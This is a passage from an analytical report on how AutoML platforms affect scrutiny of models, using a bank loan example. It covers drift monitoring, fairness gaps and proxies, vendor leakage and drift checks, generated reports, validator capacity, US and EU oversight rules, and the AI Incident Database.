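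These researchers disclosed the gaps, so using AutoML had not stopped them from noticing. But they were writing for journals, which expect a discussion of limitations. A hospital department or a bank that builds a model for its own use may never have to write one.

An external test can also be too small to be reassuring. *T2-FLAIR digital subtraction radiomics versus neuroradiologist visual assessment for differentiating IDH-mutant astrocytomas* (2026) describes a brain-tumour model trained with the AutoML tool AutoGluon on 155 patients and tested on 38 from a separate cohort. The researchers carefully kept the test cohort's data out of every stage of development, but on 38 patients an accuracy of, say, 80% would have a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points.

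*A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* (2026) argues that tests on a later period, another place, a different device and a different population each reveal different failures, so passing one is no evidence of passing the others. A loan model that works in a neighbouring region may still fail after interest rates rise.

### Compared with no monitoring at all

Automatic monitoring has large blind spots, but many models get no monitoring at all. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners. Of these, 23% said they did not monitor their deployed systems, and another 28% relied on manual checks or user feedback. The paper also cites earlier research with 188 practitioners, which found that most deployed models went unmonitored. Neither study separates AutoML models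 from hand-built ones, but together they make it unlikely that hand-built models usually get careful monitoring that would be lost by switching to an AutoML platform.

Platforms are also good at detecting some of the most common faults. Practitioners in six of the seven focus groups named broken or incorrect data as a problem, and it was the dominant kind of failure overall. A monitor that counts missing values and compares inputs with the training data will catch many such faults on the first day. A team without one may not learn of a fault until it gets what some participants called "an angry phone call". A platform that turns on these checks by default probably adds scrutiny for many teams, provided somebody reads the alerts.

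That condition is hard to meet. According to Naveed and colleagues' review, software does most of the detection and alerting, but people still do much of the setting up of monitors and investigating of problems. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, 40% of respondents said that identifying and fixing a problem takes at least three days. An unmonitored team might take longer, or never find the problem, but the survey doesn't report separate times for teams with and without monitoring.

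Input monitoring adds no protection against a change in how borrowers repay, and it might do harm. A manager who sees a flat stability chart every month may feel less need to ask how recent loans are doing. That would be an omission error like those researchers have found with other automated warnings. Nobody seems to have tested this for model monitoring. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, nine evaluated it in live use and only two included a user study. To measure any harm, researchers could give some teams a dashboard of inputs and others only a monthly list of loan outcomes, double the default rate without changing the applicants, and record which teams notice first.

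## Fairness: what the search optimises and what users see

Unlike drift, unequal errors between groups can be present from the day a model is deployed, because a search that ranks models by accuracy does not account for which groups the errors affect.

### How the most accurate model can be the less fair one

Suppose the bank tests its candidate models on 625 past borrowers, treating each as a new applicant. In group A, 400 repaid and 100 defaulted. In group B, 100 repaid and 25 defaulted, so the default rate is 20% in both groups. One candidate, model X, would approve 320 of the 400 borrowers who repaid in group A and 66 of the 100 who repaid in group B.

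The share of creditworthy applicants that a model approves is its true positive rate. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in that rate between two groups:

320/400 − 66/100 = 80% − 66% = 14 percentage points

The table compares model X with two other candidates. All three reject 80 of the defaulters in group A and 22 of those in group B.

| Model | Creditworthy approved in A | Creditworthy approved in B | Gap | Overall accuracy |
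|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 320 of 400 | 66 of 100 | 14 points | 78.1% |
| Y | 308 of 400 | 77 of 100 | 0 points | 77.9% |
| Z | 264 of 400 | 66 of 100 | 0 points | 69.1% |

A search for accuracy alone picks X, because it is right about one more person than Y. Compared with Y, X correctly approves 12 more people in group A (3% of that group's creditworthy applicants) and 11 fewer in group B (11% of that group's). Accuracy counts every person equally, so a small improvement for a large group can outweigh a large loss for a small one. X's lead of one person in 625 could also easily be due to chance.

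*Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) describes other causes of the same result. The data may contain too few people from a group, or the columns may reveal less about its members. Strong regularisation, which penalises complicated models, can produce a model that fits only the majority. But the paper also cites experiments in which stronger regularisation often made results fairer, so a platform can't solve the problem with a single regularisation setting.

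A person who builds five models by hand and keeps the most accurate one makes the same mistake. AutoML compares more candidates, so near-ties like X and Y are probably more common. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy also gives users no reason to look at the second model.

The bank also can't measure the gap among people it turned down in the past, because it never saw whether they would have repaid.

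### Why deleting the column leaves proxies

Deleting the column that records ethnicity stops the model from using it directly, but the model can still use proxies, which are other columns that carry much of the same information. If 80 of group B's 125 members and 50 of group A's 500 live in one district, 62% of the people in that district belong to group B, compared with 9% of those elsewhere. A model that gives people from that district lower scores would therefore mostly affect group B. Columns that each reveal little can also identify a group well in combination, so checking them one at a time may not be enough.

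A search keeps a proxy, as it keeps a leaking column, because it raises the score. But proxies are harder to judge because many are also legitimate predictors. Income, for example, may differ between groups and still affect whether someone can repay a loan.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders handle fairness. Reviewers ask whether each column has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and test whether it correlates strongly with a protected characteristic such as race. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of columns. A platform that generates hundreds of new columns would give these reviewers far more to check.

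Deleting the column also makes the gap harder to measure. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally don't have borrowers' self-reported race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Many also keep race data from the people who build models and have a separate team test for disparities. An engineer told Black and colleagues that when a model failed the test, the builders weren't allowed to see the analysis and learned only that they had to change the model.

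At a lender where a separate team tests models for fairness, AutoML doesn't remove that testing from the builder's job, because it was never part of it. Companies outside regulated lending may have no such team, so the AutoML user may be the only person in a position to notice a fairness gap.

### An experiment with a warning and a chart

Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026), in *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, tested whether a small change to a tool would help such users. They recruited 48 non-experts in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and excluded 14 who failed attention checks or did not follow instructions. This left 17 in each of two randomly assigned groups.

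Participants had ten minutes to build the best-performing model they could from 10,000 US mortgage records. They ticked the columns they wanted, which could include race, gender and ethnicity, and chose one of three algorithms. The baseline group saw only example predictions and two measures of performance. In the other group, anyone who ticked a sensitive column saw a caution, which they could ignore, that the column could introduce bias. After training, this group also saw a chart of the true positive rate for each demographic group.

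| Result | Baseline | Warning and chart | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive columns used, out of 3 (average) | 2.35 | 1.12 | 0.0018 |
| Equal opportunity gap (average) | 0.142 | 0.047 | 0.0029 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 | 0.27 |
| Moral acceptability of own model, out of 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 0.09 |

The gap, measured as the largest difference between any two groups by race, gender or ethnicity, fell by about two-thirds. The medians imply that at least nine of the 17 baseline participants used all three sensitive columns, and at least nine of those who had the warning still used one or more.

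This is good evidence that people without training will act on fairness information if a tool shows it to them. But with only 17 people per group, the size of the effect is uncertain. Li and Toxtli-Hernández also don't report accuracy for each group, so it is unclear whether the smaller gaps came with lower accuracy.

The same people got both the warning and the chart, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The warning appeared only for columns that the researchers had labelled as sensitive, so ticking a proxy such as district would not have triggered it. The chart would reveal a gap whatever its cause. If most of the effect came from the warning, a similar feature would do little about proxies.

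Participants also chose the columns themselves, which is when the warning appeared. Users may never make that choice on a platform that starts with every column and lets the search decide, as Databricks' tool did by default. No participant built a model by hand, so the experiment compares two versions of an automated tool and can't show whether automation makes people less careful about fairness.

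The mortgage data record whether a lender approved each application, not whether the borrower repaid. A true positive was therefore someone a lender had approved, so a model could have had no gap between groups while copying the lenders' past discrimination.

The researchers expected people to find their models more acceptable after getting fairness information. Average acceptability was lower instead, though this could be due to chance. A real drop would fit the earlier point that trust can fall even when a model improves.

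### What four commercial tools offered

The tools on sale in 2023 gave users less help than that, according to *Democratise with Care* by Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan (2023), who is not the Narayanan who co-wrote the leakage survey. He had RapidMiner Studio, H2O Studio, DataRobot and Dataiku each predict credit default using a Portuguese bank's marketing data, which included customers' ages and marital status.

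None of the four tools had users state what the model was for, or warned them about its limitations in a particular use. None had features for building a model with fairness in mind. Only RapidMiner highlighted sensitive columns, and only Dataiku let users measure fairness, with a choice of four metrics including equal opportunity.

The finding about DataRobot does not match the company's current documentation. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness* describes tests for up to ten protected columns, five types of fairness metric, and techniques that adjust a model to reduce a disparity. These features may not be new, since a product page about them includes a screenshot dated May 2021, two years before Narayanan published his results. The version he used may have lacked them, or he may have missed them. A non-expert could miss them too, because users have to open the advanced options and then a separate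 tab, or set up the tests after the search.

The finding about Dataiku seems to hold up better. Dataiku's *Model Fairness Report* (2020) is an add-on that leaves the choice of metric to the user. Dataiku's *Tutorial* on responsible AI still uses the add-on and also teaches people to test for proxies. The findings about H2O and RapidMiner are three years old and may be out of date.

DataRobot's automatic fairness adjustments do not work in projects that split the data by date, so a bank that wants a realistic test for next year's applicants has to give them up. The adjustments also apply to only one protected column at a time. By default, they cover only the three most accurate eligible models, so a fairer model further down the leaderboard may get no attention.

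### Searching for a less discriminatory model

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a task often has many equally accurate models, some with smaller disparities than others. Automated search could also find one with smaller disparities.

US law gives lenders a reason to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities between groups. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that harms one group more than another can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. A lender can defend a model by showing that it serves a business need, but a rejected applicant can respond by producing such an alternative. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), some courts have placed the burden of a reasonable search on the defendant.

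Most of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about search with a method called drop-one, in which they remove one column, retrain the model, and check whether the disparity shrinks. This works poorly when several columns together act as a proxy, because removing one leaves the rest. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models and pick the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best. This is much like an AutoML search with a different rule for choosing the winner, and it would find model Y.

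The bank might still refuse to use Y. A former regulator said that several companies accepted no loss of performance, a rule that would exclude Y because it does worse than X by one person. Another interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model get 2.5% or 5% worse before they retrain it, yet reject a loss of that size when the purpose is to reduce a disparity.

Choosing the fairest of many candidates also brings back the problem of picking the best score by luck. It is worse for the gap than for accuracy, because the gap depends on fewer people. For model X, the standard error is

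√(0.80 × 0.20 / 400 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) ≈ 5.1 percentage points

If 50 candidates all had a true gap of 14 points and their errors were independent, the fairest-looking one would show a gap of only 2 or 3 points. If the candidates shared errors, the gap would be understated by less. As with accuracy, the remedy is to measure the gap on an untouched test set, with enough people from each group.

A small gap in true positive rates between groups does not prove that a model does not use a protected characteristic. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions, though one used gender and the other used income and tax history. A chart of true positive rates would look the same for both.

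Some lenders are also wary of using group data many times. One gives its modellers an automatic bias estimator that doesn't show them anyone's race, but limits how many times they can run it. Its lawyers worry that a modeller who ran it 150 times would in effect be building the model around race, which the law forbids. Legal staff at other firms accept the use of group data to choose between models after training, so those firms could run a large automated search that the first lender could not.

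### Whether software can settle what is fair

The dispute over automating fairness is mostly about who chooses the goal. Weerts and colleagues conclude that "fairness cannot be automated" but that AutoML can help. It can compare models on many metrics quickly, prevent coding errors in the evaluation, and leave people more time to examine the data and consult those the model will affect. They cite experiments in which tuning an ordinary algorithm under a fairness constraint worked at least as well as using algorithms designed for fairness.

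However, somebody has to choose a metric before the search starts, and metrics can conflict. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in every group. If 10% of one group and 30% of another would default, a model that made no mistakes would approve 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. It would have no equal opportunity gap but would violate demographic parity. Which metric matters more depends on why the default rates differ and how a refused loan affects people, neither of which the bank can learn from its table of loans.

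Software can make this choice look technical. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes a test that divides one group's approval rate by another's and, by default, reports bias if the ratio is below 0.80. The flawless model would fail, with a ratio of 0.78. Model X would pass despite its 14-point gap, because it approves 68% of everyone in group A and 55% of everyone in group B, a ratio of 0.81. Yet the same product has an optional search score that would penalise model X, because only ratios between 0.9 and 1.11 count as acceptable.

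The default of 0.80 matches the "four-fifths rule", which Weerts and colleagues say applies only to a very narrow area of US labour law. A bank that accepts the default would adopt a standard that nobody there had discussed.

A model can also satisfy a fairness metric without helping anyone. Model Z closes the gap by rejecting 56 more creditworthy applicants in group A than model X does, while group B gains nothing. A search that also optimises for accuracy would rank Y above Z, and Weerts and colleagues agree that extreme cases like Z are unlikely to be selected, but they warn that milder versions are hard to detect.

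They therefore see more value in showing users every model that no other model beats on both accuracy and fairness, which here means X and Y. A search with a fixed limit of, say, 5 points on the gap would return only Y. The bank would get the fairer model, but nobody would see that choosing it means refusing 12 creditworthy people in group A and approving 11 more in group B. The bank might well consider that a good exchange, but it would have to justify the choice to the 12 people it refused.

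Another concern is automation bias. People may assume that a tool with a fairness setting has taken care of fairness, and ignore anything it doesn't measure, such as how the model treats people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Weerts and colleagues infer this from research on other tools and did not observe users of fairness-aware AutoML. They recommend adding friction to make users stop and think. Some vendors reassure users instead. In *Fairness in the Train Using AutoML tool*, the mapping software company Esri promises a model that "does not exhibit bias or discrimination against protected groups".

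Leaving the question open also has disadvantages. At many of the lenders in Black and colleagues' interviews, fairness staff argue with modellers over how much accuracy to give up, and business executives decide. Some modellers treat a difference in the sixth decimal place as meaningful. Several interviewees wanted regulators to set a numerical threshold. This would at least give fairness staff a minimum that their colleagues couldn't negotiate below, as long as the bank didn't treat meeting it as proof that a model was fair.

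US regulators are now less likely to supply that number. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main credit rule in April 2026, effective in July (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Two organisations sued over the credit rule in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), and California's legislature has passed a bill to increase the state's own fair-lending enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

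Legal pressure was the main reason lenders tested for disparities. One interviewee told Black and colleagues that without it, "we wouldn't even do this review". If lenders that adopt AutoML now do fewer fairness reviews, the cause may be the change in the law rather than AutoML.

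## What vendors' checks and approval rules add

Lenders that no longer fear a lawsuit may stop reviewing their models for fairness, but their software can still run the guardrails that AutoML vendors build in. These automatic checks warn about a suspected fault or block it. Many organisations also require someone to approve a model before it goes into service.

A guardrail that removes a leaking column stops the fault without human scrutiny. A guardrail that only warns needs a person to investigate and act, and an approval rule depends entirely on people.

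### What six platforms check

The table compares documented features of six platforms. A dash, or a platform's absence from a cell, does not mean the platform lacks the feature.

| Check | DataRobot | H2O Driverless AI | Google Vertex AI, Azure, SageMaker, Dataiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | On by default; warns, and removes the strongest suspects | On by default; warns, and removes near-perfect predictors | SageMaker warns in a report the user runs; Azure checks only the data's format automatically |
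| Drift | Monitors deployed models, with thresholds for each one | Warns if training and test data differ; can drop columns | Google can split test data by date, but not by default |
| Fairness | User sets up the tests; reports gaps and can adjust models | User chooses the groups; reports gaps | SageMaker measures gaps after training; Dataiku reports them in an add-on |
| Generated report | On request | On by default | – |
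| Approval gate | – | Deployment to its prediction server needs a manual step by default | – |

The leakage checks show how much a platform leaves to its users. DataRobot scores how well each column predicts the outcome by itself, and a perfect predictor scores 1. According to DataRobot's *Data quality checks*, the platform warns users about columns that score above 0.85 and by default removes those above 0.975. Driverless AI uses AUROC instead, and H2O.ai's *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI* gives default thresholds of 0.8 for notifying the user and 0.999 for dropping the column.

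The calls column in the earlier leakage example, where staff called 90% of defaulters, has an AUROC of 0.925. DataRobot's score is a normalised Gini, which for a yes-or-no outcome usually works out as

2 × AUROC − 1 = 2 × 0.925 − 1 = 0.85

The calls column is therefore exactly on DataRobot's warning threshold, and Driverless AI would warn about it. Neither platform would remove it, even if staff had called every defaulter, because the column would then score 0.95 on DataRobot's scale and 0.975 on Driverless AI's. If staff had called only 40% of defaulters, the scores would be 0.35 and 0.675, and neither platform would warn about it.

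Automatic removal therefore catches columns that nearly copy the outcome, and people have to judge the rest. DataRobot's *Target leakage* page states that no method can identify leakage with complete accuracy.

Some settings switch the protection off. DataRobot's automatic removal does not apply if an analyst supplies their own list of columns, though an analyst who has made a list has at least looked at the columns. Driverless AI has a "kaggle" mode, named after a competition website, that lets some preprocessing steps learn from the test rows as well as the training rows. H2O.ai discloses this in *Experiment configuration*, but the mode shows that an AutoML platform does not always prevent leaks between rows.

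Platforms also repair some data problems automatically. If an unusual value such as 9999 appears suspiciously often in an income column, DataRobot treats it as missing, fills in the median, and adds a column that marks the affected rows. This usually makes sense, but an analyst who had to make the repair by hand might have asked why so many customers had no recorded income.

The other platforms' checks seem to rely more on the user. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a data-quality report in SageMaker that lists leakage among its high-priority warnings, but the user has to run it. SageMaker's fairness tool offers several measures, and AWS explains each one, but somebody has to decide which matters. Packt's *Understanding how AutoML works on Azure*, a chapter from a technical book, describes automatic "data guardrails" that check whether the data is in the right format, a check the calls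 column would pass.

### One true warning among ten false ones

Suppose a platform screens a table of 200 columns, one of which leaks, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The expected number of false warnings is

199 × 0.05 ≈ 10

Even if the platform always flags the leaking column, only about one warning in 11 is true. An analyst who has time to investigate three of the 11, chosen at random, has a 27% chance of picking the true one.

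A warning is less likely to be correct if most tables have no leak. If one project in ten contains a leaking column, ten projects produce about 100 false warnings and one true one. An analyst could investigate dozens of warnings without finding a fault, and might then stop looking. Nearly every project would have some warnings, so their presence would not help a manager decide which project needed attention.

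A vendor can reduce false alarms by raising a check's threshold, but the check will then miss more real faults. H2O.ai has raised the threshold sharply in Driverless AI's check for shifts between datasets. The check trains a model to predict whether a row comes from the training data or the test data. If a single column makes this easy, its values have shifted. The default threshold for dropping a column was 0.6 in the version 1.7 manual, *Expert Settings*, and is now 0.999. On this scale, 0.5 means the model is only guessing.

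A low threshold could lead the software to drop the income column when wages rise, even though the bank still needs it. H2O.ai's "compliant" mode, which favours simpler models, switches off this dropping because it is a "bit risky without fine-tuning". In that mode, a shift produces at most a warning, and someone has to decide whether the shift matters.

Better presentation can also make false alarms quicker to check. If six of the 11 flagged columns come from the collections department's database, one phone call might be enough to check all six. A platform could group warnings by source if the bank had recorded where each column came from.

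### Explanations that people misread

Many platforms show how much each column contributes to a prediction. A reviewer could use this display to spot the calls column, but only if they read it correctly. *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, examined whether data scientists read such displays correctly. The researchers observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools to look for common problems in data and models, and surveyed 197. The tools were SHAP, a widely used package that divides each prediction among the columns, and InterpretML, which can build models simple enough to plot each column's effect separately.

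The participants were data scientists, the tools' intended users, yet they trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study did not compare AutoML users with manual modellers, so it does not show that automation causes the misreading. But an AutoML user may have only the charts to rely on, without the knowledge a manual modeller gains from building the model.

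Driverless AI also uses SHAP, but its displays have limits that are easy to overlook. H2O.ai's *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page* explains that the search may merge several columns into a new one. By default, the display splits the new column's contribution evenly among the originals. If a column made from age and income contributes 5, age and income are each shown as contributing 2.5, even if the contribution came entirely from income. If the search merged the calls column with three others, calls would get only a quarter of the credit, and a reviewer looking for one suspiciously dominant column might miss it.

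Merged columns also have coded names. One of H2O.ai's examples combines a past bill with education, marital status and sex. A reviewer checking whether the model uses sex would have to notice the word "sex" at the end of the column's long name.

Another chart shows how the average prediction changes as one column changes. By default it covers only the ten most important columns, and it never includes categorical columns with 20 or more values. A city bank's table could easily list more than 20 districts, so the chart would omit the district column, which acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The average can also mislead if a column raises the predicted risk for some borrowers and lowers it for others.

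Driverless AI also trains simpler models to imitate the main one, so people can study them. In H2O.ai's example, the main model gives a borrower an 85% risk of default and a simpler one gives 90%. H2O.ai describes the resulting understanding as heuristic rather than mathematically precise.

The result in the fairness display depends on which rate the reviewer chooses. The display divides one group's rate by another's and by default accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. Model X, from the earlier fairness example, approves 66% of creditworthy applicants in group B and 80% in group A, a ratio of 0.825, so it passes. If the reviewer instead compares how often the model refuses creditworthy applicants, the rates are 34% in group B and 20% in group A, a ratio of 1.7, and it fails. H2O.ai also warns that group averages may miss discrimination against particular individuals, especially in complex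 models.

Even someone who reads a chart correctly may draw the wrong conclusion. A loan officer who sees that collections calls matter a lot may find this reassuring, because people who get such calls often default. The chart does not show that staff made the calls after the default.

### Reports that nobody has to read

By default, Driverless AI writes a report after every experiment, according to H2O.ai's *Mli_autodoc configuration*. An H2O.ai tutorial, *Task 11*, lists the report's contents, including the training data, any shifts the platform detected, the validation method and the final set of columns. DataRobot offers a similar Word document on request, but not for projects that take account of time. A bank that tests its model on a later year therefore gets neither this report nor the automatic fairness adjustments.

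Generated reports are probably more complete than most manual modellers' notes. A validator can look up how the platform split the data without finding the person who ran it, so checks take less work.

They also let a team satisfy a documentation rule without thinking about the model. An analyst who has to write a sentence explaining why the table includes collections calls may realise that new applicants won't have had any. A report generator can list the column, but it has no information about why the bank put it there.

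H2O.ai's *Using AutoDoc* describes an extreme case in which older versions of the software produced reports even for some restarted experiments they could not document. Each report contained only a sentence saying that the feature did not support such experiments yet. Reports on models that customers add themselves can also contain entries such as "unavailable". An approver who checked only that the file existed would accept either kind of report.

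No one knows how often people file these reports unread. A bank could find out with little effort by putting an absurd figure, such as a borrower's age of 900, into a few reports and counting how many approvers notice.

A careful reader would still miss many faults, as they would have in the civil war papers. A generated report on the bank's loan model would accurately describe a proper test set and an excellent score without revealing the leak.

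### Independent validation and its capacity

A platform's manual deployment step is a much weaker safeguard than independent validation, which is review by people who did not build the model. By default, Driverless AI does not send a finished model to its prediction server, so someone has to do it by hand. Someone could check the model before then, but unless the bank sets further rules, the analyst who built the model can also deploy it.

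A validator from another team has no reason to defend the model and may have different habits from the analyst's. The validator can also question the choice of data, which a platform does not check. But outsiders need more time and may not know how collections staff work. It is probably best for the validator to question both the people who supplied the data and those who ran the software.

Reviewer time limits how much validation a bank can do. Suppose it has four validators who each complete 12 reviews a year:

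4 × 12 = 48 reviews

If the bank has 40 models, its four validators can review every one each year and have time for eight more reviews. If AutoML helps it build 300, the same team can review only 16% of them a year. To cover all 300, the bank would need 25 validators, or the four would have to cut each review from about 21 working days to about three, which would leave little time to rebuild old loan applications or interview staff.

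Retraining can cause the same shortage without any new projects. If a platform rebuilds each of the original 40 models every month, it produces 480 versions a year, and 48 reviews cover 10% of them. Reviewing the retraining procedure once takes much less work, but it would not reveal that last month's data came from a broken payment system.

The usual reply is to review riskier models more often. Of its 300 models, the bank might review 20 in a high tier every year and 80 in a middle tier every three years. That takes about 47 reviews a year, which the team can manage. The remaining 200 would get only automatic monitoring. This is sensible if the models are in the right tiers, because a check is worth more when a fault would do more harm.

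Tiered approval is vulnerable because someone has to assign a model's tier before anyone has examined the model closely. A team that wants to deploy quickly has a reason to describe its model as low-risk. A tier can also become too low, for example if a bank builds a model to choose who gets a marketing email and later uses it to set credit limits.

Many low-risk models can also share one fault. If analysts built all 200 on the same platform with the same random split, a poor default could affect dozens of them, though none seemed worth a review on its own. Reviewing the middle tier every four years instead of three would free eight reviews a year for low-risk models chosen at random. If 30% of those models shared a fault, and each review had a 60% chance of finding it, eight reviews would find it at least once about 80% of the time:

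1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.6)⁸ ≈ 0.80

### What US guidance asks of banks

Much of this thinking comes from bank regulation. In the United States, the main document was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which asked banks to use validators independent of the people who built the model and to review each model at least once a year. On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

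The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and can get it changed. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. Expertise makes them more likely to find a fault, and standing makes the bank more likely to act on it.

Regulators now make risk central to model review. The rigor of a review should depend on the model's "materiality", which combines its purpose with how much business depends on it. A bank may do little more with immaterial models than list them, monitor their performance and watch for changes that would make them material. The regulators also recommend looking at risks that models share, such as those from common data or methods, which would include a bad default setting in a model-building platform.

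Other parts give banks more freedom. There is no fixed yearly review. Validation usually comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may deploy first and add controls, such as limits on use. The regulators also write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how a bank organises its risk staff. This wording makes it easier to put validators close to the people whose work they review, although a small expert team can do better than a large department that fills in forms.

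The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks validate vendors' products and keep monitoring them, even if the vendor keeps its code secret. For an AutoML user, that would reasonably include checking the platform's default data split and leakage-detection thresholds.

The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI. An ordinary loan model seems to be covered whoever builds it, but if an AI agent builds it, the guidance leaves the bank to decide how to control the agent.

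### What the EU AI Act asks of developers and users

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the Act treats credit assessment as a high-risk use. Under Article 14, a high-risk system's developer, which the Act calls the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

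According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must also enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the page calls automation bias. If the bank uses an AutoML platform to build a loan model for its own use, the bank would normally be the provider, so this duty would fall on it rather than on the platform's vendor.

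Awareness alone may not achieve much, given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training and instructions. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the duty would be hard to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a provider could warn loan officers about over-reliance, but their employer could still give them only two minutes for each application.

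Article 14 also mainly concerns people who use a finished model, and the faults described in this report usually arise earlier. A loan officer looking at a single application sees no collections calls and a low predicted risk, and neither looks odd. The fault is visible only to someone who looks at many cases and notices that the model approves almost everyone. The duty to watch for unexpected behaviour could cover this if the bank assigns somebody to look at the totals.

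The Act requires something close to a true approval gate for certain remote biometric identification systems, but not for loans. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

These duties were due to apply to credit models from August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. A bank's model that is in service when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. It is unclear how this exemption applies to a platform that rebuilds the model every month and may choose a different algorithm each time.

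Under the same regulation, organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough; they need only take measures that support their learning. But the regulation also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could give them the data column that a platform's fairness check needs.

### Whether people find more faults

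Automatic removal almost certainly prevents some faults, because a search cannot use a column it never receives. The bank benefits even if nobody looks, but this does not increase scrutiny and can hide a useful clue. When Driverless AI drops a column, it records the reason in a file inside a zip archive. An analyst who doesn't open that file may never learn that collections data got into the table, and so may not ask what else came from the same source.

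The vendors make claims about their warnings but don't give measurements to support them. DataRobot says on one page that its leakage display has many visual indicators that "prompt you to take action", and on another that its data checks save time in finding and fixing problems. Microsoft's *Build AI you can trust with responsible ML* presents its tools as a way to put principles of responsible AI into practice. These claims may be true, and DataRobot could test its own by reporting how often customers drop a column after a yellow warning and how often a flagged column ends up in a deployed model.

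The best direct evidence is Li and Toxtli-Hernández's mortgage experiment, which tested a fairness warning and chart. A leakage warning might not work as well, because a leaking column raises the score that users are trying to improve, and the warning can't prove that the column is illegitimate.

In the prescribing experiments, correct alerts cut missed errors by roughly 40%, and incorrect support raised them by roughly 30%. If data scientists responded to leakage checks in the same way, and missed equally many faults without help, a check would reduce missed faults overall only if it caught more than about 43% of real faults (0.3 / 0.7). Analysts have more time than prescribers, so the true figure could be quite different. But a check that misses most leaks could plausibly be worse than no check if users take the lack of a warning as approval.

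Independent review has somewhat better support. The civil war papers had all been through peer review, but two skilled outsiders who looked beyond the written reports and examined the work itself still found leakage in a third of them. Bank validators with three days for each model would probably find less.

The evidence for generated reports is weakest. They clearly produce more records, which help investigators after a failure and make checks cheaper. If a check is worth $6,000 and a report cuts its cost from $7,000 to $3,000, the check becomes worthwhile, but someone still has to do it.

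The number of completed reviews doesn't show how well reviewers find faults either. If 5% of models have a serious fault and reviewers find 60% of those faults, the bank's 48 annual reviews would find none in 23% of years (0.97⁴⁸). A year without findings could therefore result from sound models, poor reviews or chance. The bank could measure how often reviewers find faults by planting a known fault in a few of the models sent for review, though this would use up some of the 48 reviews.

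## What incident reports can and cannot show

A bank can plant faults in its own models and count how many its reviewers miss, but nobody has such a count for models in general. Outsiders mostly learn about a faulty model after it has done harm and somebody has written about it, so collections of incident reports are an obvious place to look for AutoML failures.

### How a case enters the AI Incident Database

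The AI Incident Database is a public collection founded on the idea that AI, like air and road transport, needs a record of past failures. By 2024 it held more than 750 incidents (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024). Members of the public and experts submit news articles, court filings and similar documents, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or doesn't belong in the database.

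The editors' rules are in Atherton and McGregor (2026), *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. A new incident has to pass five tests:

1. A specific event took place.
2. The source identifies an AI system.
3. The system helped cause the harm, meaning that the same harm probably would not have happened without it.
4. Somebody suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, beyond ordinary inconvenience.
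5. At least one source supports the essential facts.

Editors of the AI Incident Database file a risk that has not yet led to an event as an "issue" rather than an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that a backlog of issues had built up within two years of the database's launch.

These rules work better for a car crash than for a defect that causes no obvious failure. If the bank's loan model turns down a reliable borrower, the borrower gets a rejection letter and probably never learns that the model was at fault. If a leaking column makes the bank approve too many loans, the bank loses money and has little reason to publicise it. A study that finds a statistical disparity but can't identify the decisions behind it also counts only as an issue.

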